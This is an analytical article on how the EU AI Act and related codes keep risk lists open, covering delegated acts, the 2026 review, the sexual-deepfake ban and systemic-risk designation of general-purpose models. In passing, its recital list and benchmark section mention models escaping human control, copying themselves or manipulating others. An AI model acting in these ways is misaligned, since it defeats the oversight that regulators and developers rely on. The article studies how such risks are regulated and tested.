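# Open-ended risk clauses and procedures for adding new systemic risk categories in AI rules

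## How AI rules list risks and leave the lists open

Laws and codes on artificial intelligence usually name the risks that developers and regulators must address. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a shorter list. California's frontier AI law defines catastrophic risk, and the EU's Digital Services Act sets out risk categories for very large online platforms and search engines.

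Most of these texts also include a way to cover risks they do not name. An open-ended clause is a provision that requires or allows assessment of risks missing from a law's list. An unlisted risk is one that does not appear in the list but may fall under the law's general definition.

The AI Act shows why legislators want such clauses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, based its 2021 proposal for the Act on lists of uses. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to revise the scheme to add a category for general-purpose models before the Act became law (Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*).

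### Why rules list risks at all

A list lets a company check whether a rule covers its product before it spends money on compliance. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the European Commission says the AI Act is needed partly because of legal uncertainty and the danger that national authorities would each respond differently. Whether the Act's requirements apply to a product matters a great deal to the company. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

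Lists also let regulators compare results, which is hard when each developer picks its own risks. If five developers must all assess whether their models help people build biological weapons, a regulator can lay the five assessments side by side, and researchers have a reason to build shared tests.

A list of risks can draw attention away from the risks it leaves out. Evaluations take staff, computing power and time before a release, and a sensible compliance team devotes these first to the items an inspector will check. Among those items, measurable ones have a further advantage. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, points out that AI in critical infrastructure or medical equipment poses tangible, quantifiable threats to life, while threats to democracy and fundamental rights are diffuse and much harder to put into a risk assessment.

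Broad wording may not be enough to make organisations consider every kind of risk. In the neighbouring field of data protection, EU law requires some organisations to assess how their data processing affects people's rights and freedoms. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil society groups, says that a good assessment should look at all fundamental rights, but that the vast majority of organisations put data security first. EDRi gives no count and was campaigning against a text that lets companies reuse these assessments, so this is only an experienced observer's impression.

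Open lists also have a drawback, because a company that must look for "other risks" has some freedom to decide that there are none. Carey argues that the AI Act's flexible notion of systemic risk undermines legal certainty and leaves key decisions about what it covers to the companies that build the models.

### The parts of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by risk into banned practices, high-risk uses, systems with transparency duties (a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine), and everything else. General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products, have a separate chapter. Three parts of the Act matter for open lists. The dates below follow the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

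| Part of the Act | What it contains | How it can change | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited list (Article 5) | Banned practices, such as social scoring | New legislation only | 2 February 2025; for the bans added in 2026, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk list (Annex III) | Uses within eight areas, such as software that sorts job applications | The Commission can add, modify or remove uses; a new area needs legislation | 2 December 2027 |
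| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Chapter V) | Duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks | The Commission can change the threshold for which models count; the definition of systemic risk needs legislation | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The first two parts are lists, but for general-purpose models the binding text has a definition instead. Under Article 3(65) in the European Commission's consolidated text, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

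"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and a capability that put a model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026.

Examples appear only in the preamble, whose recitals help to interpret the law but impose no duties. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's edition, introduces them with the words "include, but are not limited to". It begins with broad harms:

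- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety;
- negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security;
- the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

It then adds risks that international approaches have "so far" identified:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intent;
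- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

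Some of these examples fit the definition poorly. Article 3(65) requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, yet much weaker models can produce discriminatory text or false news stories. A developer can therefore cite the definition to leave bias out of an assessment, even though a regulator can cite the recital to include it. Much of the later argument about which risks belong on a list starts from this conflict between the definition and the recital.

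### Four ways to keep a list open

Legislators can let the executive amend the list. In EU law they usually do this through delegated acts, binding measures by which the Commission amends or supplements specified parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. Under *Article 7*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the AI Act, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including the harm the use has already caused, the number of people it could affect and whether they can realistically opt out. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission describes the threshold as a "demonstrable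 and comparable risk" and adds that novelty or public concern alone does not meet it. The Commission cannot add a use outside the eight areas this way, however dangerous the use is.

A law can schedule reviews of its risk lists. *Article 112*, again in the European Commission's edition, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the high-risk and prohibited lists need amending; its first report came out in May 2026. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether the high-risk list needs new or wider areas. Officials must review the lists and report, but changing a list requires a separate procedure. A legal deadline also doesn't guarantee a punctual or useful review. In a 2018 audit, the European Court of Auditors found that review clauses were common in EU laws but often unclearly drafted, and that the Commission rarely explained to legislators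 why reviews were late.

Another approach requires developers to look for new risks themselves. Under the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk "should assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", according to *Recital 115* in the European Commission's edition. The duty extends beyond the named risks, and the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for finding unlisted ones. It makes sense to give developers this duty because they see a new model months before anyone else does. But Carey's objection applies fully here, because the company that does the search also decides what it has found.

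Finally, outside experts or a regulator can single out a particular model. The AI Act's Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission, and one of its tasks is to alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition, the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, the relevant facts and a contact point at the developer. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the Commission's implementing rules, requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The Commission may then demand information and evaluate the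 model, but it does not have to. It can also, on its own initiative, designate a model as posing systemic risk. Neither an alert nor a designation adds a category to any list, although an alert can direct scrutiny at a risk that no list contains.

### How the Commission makes a delegated act

Article 290 of the EU's founding treaty, in the version that the European Union (2016) published, allows legislators to delegate power over only "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must spell out the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. *Article 97*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, applies these limits.

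1. Parliament and the Council fix in the law itself what the Commission may change. Article 97 refers to each provision by number. The high-risk list and the threshold for systemic-risk models are there, along with more technical matters such as documentation. The prohibited list and the definition of systemic risk are not.
2. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024. (For two powers that the legislators added in 2026, the five years run from 27 July 2026.) The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends. The power then renews itself for another five years, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end.
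3. Before it adopts an act, the Commission consults experts whom each member state designates.
4. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
5. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they will not object.
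6. Either institution can revoke the power at any time. Delegated acts already in force remain valid.

A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and neither can amend it. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority. In 2022, opponents of a delegated act on which energy investments count as green needed 353 votes in Parliament and fell short, EU Law Live reported. Objections sometimes succeed. In April 2024, Parliament rejected a Commission threshold for nanomaterials in food because it said the threshold lacked a sound scientific basis, according to Parltrack, a database of parliamentary files.

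Under ordinary legislation, by contrast, the Commission proposes a text, Parliament and the Council can each amend it, and it becomes law only once both have approved the same version. In the 2019–2024 term, laws agreed at first reading took an average of 17 months and those that went to a second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024).

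Those averages make delegated acts look faster than they are. The 17 months cover a whole procedure, while the three-month objection period starts only after the Commission has gathered evidence, consulted experts and adopted its text. Legislation can also move faster than average. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the regulation took effect on 27 July. Legislators thus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent in about eight months, not much longer than a contested delegated act might take from first draft to entry into force. A firmer difference is that legislation can change any part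 of the Act, including the parts that Article 97 leaves out.

### A yardstick for open-ended clauses

Changing a list of risks, or having the power to change it, is not the same as assessing a risk. To judge whether an open-ended clause has had any effect, it helps to follow an unlisted risk through five steps: naming it, screening for it, testing for it, setting a threshold and putting safeguards in place.

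A model might be able to work out who wrote an anonymous post from scattered public traces. Legislators have named the general risk in recital 110, which includes harm to privacy among its examples. A developer screens for this risk by asking whether a new model makes such identification much easier and recording the answer with reasons. It tests for the risk by giving the model posts by volunteers and counting how many authors the model identifies correctly. *Recital 114*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, describes model evaluations of this kind, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

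A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer has promised to act. It would usually appear in the company's safety framework, the document that states which severe risks the company assesses and what it does about them. Here the threshold might be a certain rate of correct identifications. Safeguards are the measures the developer then takes, which might include training the model to refuse such requests or limiting who can use it.

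Developers do not always take the steps in this order. A company may filter a model's output for a risk it has never measured, or test for years without committing to a threshold. The procedures also start at different points. A delegated act that adds a use to the high-risk list names a risk and obliges companies to manage it once the duties apply. In a yearly review, officials may only screen a suggestion and set it aside. An expert alert can lead directly to testing by the AI Office.

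A clause broadens assessment only as far as it moves an unlisted risk along these steps. A mention of "other risks" in a law doesn't count by itself, and a line in a developer's report that dismisses a risk without testing counts as screening. Developers would assess some risks without any law, because customers, researchers or their own staff worry about them. A new assessment therefore counts toward a clause only if there is some sign that the clause prompted it, such as a regulator's request, a change that followed the rule's introduction, or a company's own statement of why it did the work.

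## The first review of the AI Act's high-risk and prohibited lists

On 20 May 2026 the Commission published its first yearly review of the AI Act's high-risk and prohibited lists. It recommended no additions to the high-risk list and put about ten uses under observation. It found a gap in the prohibited list, which did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had already agreed to ban both, in a bill originally meant to simplify the Act.

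The review was due in August 2025 and was nine months late. In June 2025, *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials had postponed it to the autumn because the rules on general-purpose models were more urgent. No report appeared that autumn. In March 2026 the Commission was promising it for April, according to *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

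### What the Commission could change

The high-risk list covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, for example, it includes life and health insurance but not car insurance. The Commission could add car insurance by delegated act if the risk were high enough, because it falls within an existing area.

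Some of the eleven criteria for comparing risks favour listing a use, and others count against it. Under Article 7, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the Commission must consider whether the people affected are vulnerable, or much less powerful than the organisation using the system, and how reversible the outcome is. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits, and whether other EU laws already prevent the harm or offer redress. The article sets no weights for these criteria. The provider's own instructions and advertising determine a system's intended purpose, so the provider has some influence over how officials classify the system.

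The Act has no such criteria for the prohibited list, and the European Commission derived two conditions from the Act's aims. A new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU laws must leave a gap. Even if a practice meets both conditions, the Commission can only propose legislation.

The review did not cover new areas, which the Commission does not have to consider until August 2028. Some respondents to its consultation still asked for new areas, and the Commission assessed their suggestions against the Article 7 criteria.

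### How the Commission gathered its evidence

The AI Office consulted the public, searched a database of AI incidents, and asked member states at four meetings in May and June 2025 whether the lists needed amending. Most of those present saw no need to amend the prohibited list, and many said the same of the high-risk list. Nine governments confirmed in writing that they saw no need to amend the prohibited list, and seven did so for the high-risk list.

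The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. About 20% of responses (roughly 110) proposed additions to the high-risk list, and slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. The other respondents were not necessarily satisfied with the lists, because the consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules and the European Commission counted everyone who skipped the question about a list as satisfied with it.

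For incidents, officials relied mainly on a monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. It uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly the news. It held 3,791 incidents for the period from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, and officials sorted them into six groups:

- Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, as copyright disputes do.
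- About 10% involved products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and self-driving cars.
- Some were a matter for the Act's transparency duties, for example deepfakes without a label.
- Some described hypothetical risks that had not yet caused harm.
- The last two groups, about 30% of the total, possibly concerned the prohibited list or the high-risk list.

Officials closely examined only that 30%, or about 1,100 incidents. Two thirds of these related to the prohibited list and one third to the high-risk list. Beyond this split, the Commission used phrases such as "a considerable number" instead of figures, because the database's short summaries often lacked the detail needed for a firm classification.

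Officials left hypothetical harms out of the incident search, which made it narrower than the legal test. Under Article 7 the Commission must also consider how widely people are likely to use a system, how much harm it could do, and documented concerns that harm is likely, so a use can qualify before it has hurt anyone. Member states and respondents could still raise possible harms. One of their suggestions covered AI tools for independent, personalised learning, but the Commission decided that most of these were less risky than the listed uses, partly because it had found no incidents involving them.

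The evidence was also old. The newest incidents dated from May 2025, almost a year before publication, and the consultation had closed ten months before. A database built from news reports is also more likely to include fake videos of politicians, which journalists can easily find, than harmful exchanges between one person and a chatbot, which usually stay private. The incident search flagged fake nude images, fraud and political disinformation, but not therapy chatbots.

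### Therapy and companion chatbots

One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. Respondents to the consultation repeatedly raised concerns about these chatbots and about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Therapy chatbots offer emotional support, and companies often present them as wellbeing tools. The European Commission accepted that therapy chatbots influence users' decisions about their mental health and could do harm.

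It then checked which rules already apply. A chatbot marketed for a specific mental health condition is probably a medical device, subject to the strict rules for such devices. One that manipulates users, or exploits their vulnerability, and causes significant harm may fall under an existing ban. One that recognises emotions is already on the high-risk list, under biometrics. The Act's transparency duties also apply, and platform and data protection law may protect users further.

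That leaves a large group of products that their makers call wellbeing aids, that don't recognise emotions in the legal sense, and for which any harm they do falls short of a ban or is hard to prove. The Commission observed that most of these fit no use on the high-risk list. This is an odd reason not to add them, because only unlisted uses need adding. Under Article 7, the decision depends on a use's area and its risk compared with uses already listed. The Commission published no finding on either for therapy chatbots.

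The requirement that a new use fall within one of the eight listed areas may be the bigger obstacle, because none of them is health or wellbeing. Essential services comes closest, but its listed uses mostly concern who gets a service, such as benefits or insurance, rather than how the service affects them. A lawyer could point out that the area's title covers the "enjoyment" of essential services as well as access to them, but it is hard to call a companion app essential. If companion chatbots fall outside all eight areas, the Commission cannot add them by delegated act, no matter how much evidence of harm it has.

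On risk, several criteria favour listing. Many users are vulnerable, and damage to health never counts as easily reversible. Smith (2026) wrote in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, a critique of the review, that products of this kind had caused documented deaths in Europe; the Commission mentioned no deaths. Other criteria count against listing. People choose these chatbots and can usually stop using them, some users benefit, and other laws cover part of the risk. Officials could reasonably have decided either way, but they published no comparison of these criteria.

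Therapy chatbots therefore did not get past the screening stage. Officials named the risk, checked it against existing rules and recorded their reasons. They promised "close monitoring" and more evidence "in the coming years", but did not state what level of harm would lead the Commission to act.

### The other uses under observation

The remaining flagged uses had similar outcomes. The table gives the short version of the European Commission's reasons.

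| Use | Who raised it | Why the Commission held back |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed bans** | | |
| Malware that could harm infrastructure or databases | One member state | Cybersecurity laws seem to cover it |
| Emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration | Respondents | No evidence that high-risk duties are too weak |
| Manipulative interfaces and addictive design | Respondents | Existing bans and consumer law cover the worst cases |
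| Scams and financial fraud | Respondents; incident search | Existing bans may apply, depending on how national authorities interpret "significant" financial harm |
| **Proposed high-risk uses** | | |
| Decisions on permits, such as driving and firearms licences | One member state | Scant evidence |
| Social housing, tenant screening, utilities, more kinds of insurance, emergency evacuations | Respondents | Guidelines may clarify some cases; more data needed |
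| Debt collection | Respondents | Unclear how common it is and what harm it does |
| Infrastructure systems other than safety components | Respondents | Same reason |
| Political disinformation | Incident search | Labelling, platform and advertising laws cover part of it; guidelines may clarify the rest |

Some suggestions didn't reach this stage. The Commission decided that cameras that detect traffic offences and certain AI systems for livestock farming posed less risk than the listed uses.

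One of these reasons, given often, is that other laws cover the problem. This is a legitimate reason because other laws are a factor in both the Article 7 criteria and the Commission's own test for bans. But the Commission mostly named laws that might apply without showing how well they worked. For manipulative design, for example, it identified consumer and platform rules that could address the problem, then said it needed to monitor whether they were adequate.

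### Was it too early to amend the lists?

The Commission and the member states both said they were waiting mainly because the rules were too new. The bans had applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them would not start until August 2026. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and the Commission was still writing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Governments therefore had few real cases to judge by.

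This reason is a good one for some suggestions. Several respondents wanted the list to mention systems that manage access to social housing, but it may already cover some of them. If the Commission adds a use that is already covered, companies will wonder what else the list leaves out. Guidelines can clarify what the list covers with less trouble.

The lack of enforcement experience is a much weaker reason to leave the whole list alone. Legislators required yearly reviews from August 2025, a year before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The European Commission itself stated in its report that the Act's monitoring and revision apply before the high-risk rules do. Enforcement experience would also help little with the Article 7 test, which compares the harm of an unlisted use with that of listed ones. Inspectors who enforce the high-risk duties will learn about recruitment software and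 credit scoring, but much less about therapy chatbots, which those duties mostly don't cover. The Commission has asked authorities to look out for unlisted systems too, but mainly for those within the eight areas.

The Commission was also partly responsible for the delay. It missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, according to Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*. It had also proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which Parliament and the Council moved to 2 December 2027. If officials need experience with those duties before they amend the list, the same objection will apply to the reviews due in 2026 and 2027.

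The Commission did not make a better legal argument for waiting, which was that its power to amend the high-risk list may not yet have applied. The 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, and the Future of Life Institute accordingly lists the article as applying from 2 December 2027. Article 97, however, starts the first five-year term of the Commission's power on 1 August 2024. If the later date governs, the Commission cannot add anything to the high-risk list until December 2027, 20 months before that term ends. Even under the original timetable, Article 7 would not have applied until August 2026, after the report came out.

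Parliament and the Council added two bans to Article 5 in the summer of 2026, before the rules for enforcing the existing bans had taken effect.

### How the ban on sexual deepfakes became law

The Commission's bill of 19 November 2025, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to simplify and postpone parts of the Act and contained no new bans. In late December, the social network X released a picture-editing feature for its chatbot Grok. Users produced huge numbers of sexualised images of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*).

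On 5 January 2026, a Commission spokesman called the images illegal and disgusting (Agence Europe, *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors*). By 15 January, 57 members of Parliament from several parties had called for a ban under the AI Act (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). Spain proposed one the same month, according to a government press release (La Moncloa, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, and its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that it was considering an explicit ban (European Newsroom, *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*).

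In the Council, France and Spain both proposed wording for Article 5 in a document dated 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. Other governments commented later that month, and the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compiles their replies. Belgium backed the aim but did not want it to hold up the rest of the bill. Ireland agreed and asked for careful drafting, while Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the bill until close to August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise begin.

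The Commission was now less keen. In a written answer to four members of Parliament, Virkkunen argued that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already ensured some compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. The dispute was in effect over the second condition in the Commission's own test, whether other laws leave a gap. Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, thought they did. The Digital Services Act can deal with an AI tool that is part of a large platform, as Grok was, but not with a separate app that undresses people in photographs. The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes doesn't stop anyone from making them.

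France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole bill. By 10 March the member states had made a last-minute addition to their draft position, a ban on sexual deepfakes, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*. A day later Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had accepted, in a letter to member of Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky, that the existing bans did not cover them.

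The Council agreed its position on 13 March, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Both versions banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but only the Council's covered child sexual abuse material (Inside Privacy, *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*). Negotiators reached a deal covering both kinds of material on 7 May. After the final votes in June, the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July.

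The final text adds two prohibited practices to Article 5. One covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system to generate such material, or if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using it. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

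The ban affects how developers of image generators test and safeguard their systems. A provider can hardly know what its system will reproducibly generate without testing it, and the preamble lists compliance testing among the lawful exceptions to the ban on child abuse material. The preamble also suggests safeguards, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output. A provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate", but the regulation sets no failure rate at which a system becomes illegal.

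The ban also does not cover some of the images that prompted it. In March Seck and Maier warned that the draft versions might not cover many of the Grok pictures, such as those of women in bikinis. The final version still leaves out partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts. Companies have had to comply only since 2 December 2026, so there is little evidence yet of any effect on their testing.

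### Whether the review played a part

The published report appeared 13 days after the deal, too late to shape the ban. One of its footnotes still described the timetable for the high-risk rules as under negotiation, which suggests that officials had written much of the report before 7 May. The preamble to the new regulation mentions the duty to keep Article 5 under review but does not cite the report. It justifies the ban by the spread of AI systems that make such images.

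The review had at most a minor influence on the ban. Officials may have had some influence earlier through their letter to Lagodinsky, which reached the same conclusion on deepfakes as the later report and became public two weeks before Parliament voted. But the Council's draft already included the ban, and dozens of members of Parliament had been asking for one since January. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead members on the bill, said citizens expected the ban, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

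The review might have mattered more if it had been on time. All the incidents that pointed to the gap dated from before June 2025, more than six months before the Grok scandal. If the Commission had published its findings in August 2025, or even in the autumn, it could have included a ban in its own bill that November. It might still have chosen not to, since Bertuzzi reported in June 2025 that the review would probably describe trends and not propose major changes. Governments and members of Parliament instead added the ban in response to the scandal, and they could do so quickly because a bill to amend the Act was already before them.

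The European Commission has scheduled its next assessment for 2026, with particular attention to the flagged uses. If Article 7 applies only from December 2027, the Commission can recommend additions to the high-risk list in that assessment but will have to wait about another year to make them.

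## Delegated acts that change which models count as posing systemic risk

The Commission can amend the AI Act's high-risk list to cover new dangers. It can also amend the threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but this changes only which models the stricter rules cover. It cannot use a delegated act to add a new risk, such as harm to mental health, to the systemic risks that developers must assess.

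Coverage still matters for unlisted risks, because the duty to look for them applies only to developers whose models fall under the stricter rules.

### The compute threshold

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to judge, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (10 trillion trillion simple calculations). *Recital 111*, in the same edition, counts all the computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training for particular behaviour) and generating artificial training data.

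Developers can estimate this number before they start training. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition or they know that it will. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the stricter rules apply.

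The Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold, or to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The article sets no deadline, and it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it, but the most advanced models also keep improving, which is a reason to raise it. Raising the threshold would free some developers from the duty to look for unlisted risks.

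A model above the compute threshold comes under the rules whether its worst effect is help with a biological weapon or a harm nobody has named yet.

### Designating a single model

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It must weigh the seven criteria listed in Springlex's copy of *Annex XIII* (2024): the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), the training data, the computing used, the types of input and output, the results of evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but sets no such figure for end users. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model doesn't have to meet every criterion.

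The two criteria on users are the most likely to cover a model that poses an unfamiliar danger, because they don't depend on the type of harm or on how advanced the model is. A mediocre model with tens of millions of daily users could qualify.

A developer could object that the Act's definition limits systemic risk to the most advanced models. The European Commission's early guidance took a broader view and included risks "from other models that have an equivalent impact". That guidance doesn't bind a court, but the broader view fits Article 51 better, because the article would have little reason to mention equivalent impact if only advanced capabilities counted.

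A second power to adopt delegated acts lets the Commission change Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria. For instance, the Commission could presume that a model has high reach once it has 10 million registered end users. Of all the delegated acts for general-purpose models, one like this would probably help most in addressing unlisted risks, because it would select models by how many people they could affect. It is less clear that the Commission could use its power of "updating" to add a new criterion, such as the share of users who are children.

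### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk when the Scientific Panel alerts the AI Office to a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's text of Article 90 does not limit that risk to a list of categories or to the most advanced models. This is the broadest route in the chapter for addressing an unlisted risk.

The panel's working rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), narrow the opening in practice. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. To obtain a developer's internal data, the member in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members. The AI Office can still refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate. After receiving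 a complete alert, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it or close it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a chatbot model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for the main training run as six times the product of these numbers, or 6 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning and generating synthetic data add another 1.5 × 10^24. The total of 7.5 × 10^24 is a quarter below the threshold of 10^25.

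The chatbot has 30 million registered users in the EU, and 4,000 businesses have built products on the model. Psychiatrists suspect that very long conversations with it bring on delusions in people with no history of mental illness. They estimate that this happens to one user in 10,000 each year, or about 3,000 people. The company does not regard this as manipulation, because the model isn't steering anyone towards a goal.

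| Route | Result for this model | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Not covered | The total is below 10^25 |
| Delegated act lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 | Covered, along with every other model above the new line | The Commission must justify the change by the state of the art, not by this harm |
| Delegated act adding capability benchmarks | Probably not covered | The model scores 55 where the leading models score 90 |
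| Designation on the Commission's own initiative | Possibly covered, because of its 30 million users | With 4,000 business users, the model misses the presumption of high reach, so the Commission must establish the impact itself |
| Delegated act presuming high reach at 10 million end users | Easier to designate | Parliament or the Council may object, and the Commission must still decide to designate the model |
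| Alert from the Scientific Panel | Possibly covered, if the Commission acts on the alert | The evidence is in private conversations, 31 members must agree, and the AI Office can close the alert |

The most promising approach seems to be combining two routes, with the panel supplying evidence of the harm and the Commission then designating the model because of its reach. Either delegated act that could help would probably take months.

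Even a successful designation might not make the company address delusions. The company would have to assess systemic risks, but it could start with biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a mid-range model is probably not very dangerous. It could then argue that delusions are not a systemic risk because weaker chatbots cause them too. The Commission would reply that it had designated the model for this very harm, and a company that ignored the reasons in the decision would be taking a considerable legal risk. But the dispute would be about the definition of systemic risk, which no delegated act can change. The company could also ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

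### Whether benchmarks favour risks that already have tests

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, could supplement compute with a measure closer to what a model does. Between September 2024 and June 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts who worked on methods for classifying models. One of their six reports, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), covers safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour, rather than capability benchmarks, which test general ability. Vanschoren reviewed existing tests and proposed a way to use them. The views are the author's own, not the Commission's.

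Vanschoren concentrated on the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess, and found that the tests were at very different stages:

- For cyber offence they were fairly mature. Meta's set, for example, draws on industry standards for classifying software weaknesses and attacks.
- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, several efforts were under way.
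- For harmful manipulation, tests were at an early stage. In one from OpenAI, an AI tries to talk another AI into transferring money, which may not reveal much about how people would respond.
- For loss of control, tests were also at an early stage. The main example measures how long a task an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability, going by the time a skilled person would need. That is a measure of autonomy, and an agent can be very capable without resisting control.

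Vanschoren recommended two triggers for classification, one for general capability and one for demonstrated harmful tendencies. Testing would run in tiers to save money. Every general-purpose model would first undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a capability threshold, or that developers intended for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive tests for specific systemic risks. Vanschoren also called for standard test procedures, public support for new benchmarks and an expert group to keep them current, and suggested updates every six months.

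The tiers partly undercut the second trigger. Vanschoren wanted safety benchmarks because they can find dangerous models that are not among the most capable, but a model with modest capabilities would usually leave the process after the first tier. The chatbot in the example would not get past that tier unless the manipulation check happened to detect its effect on users.

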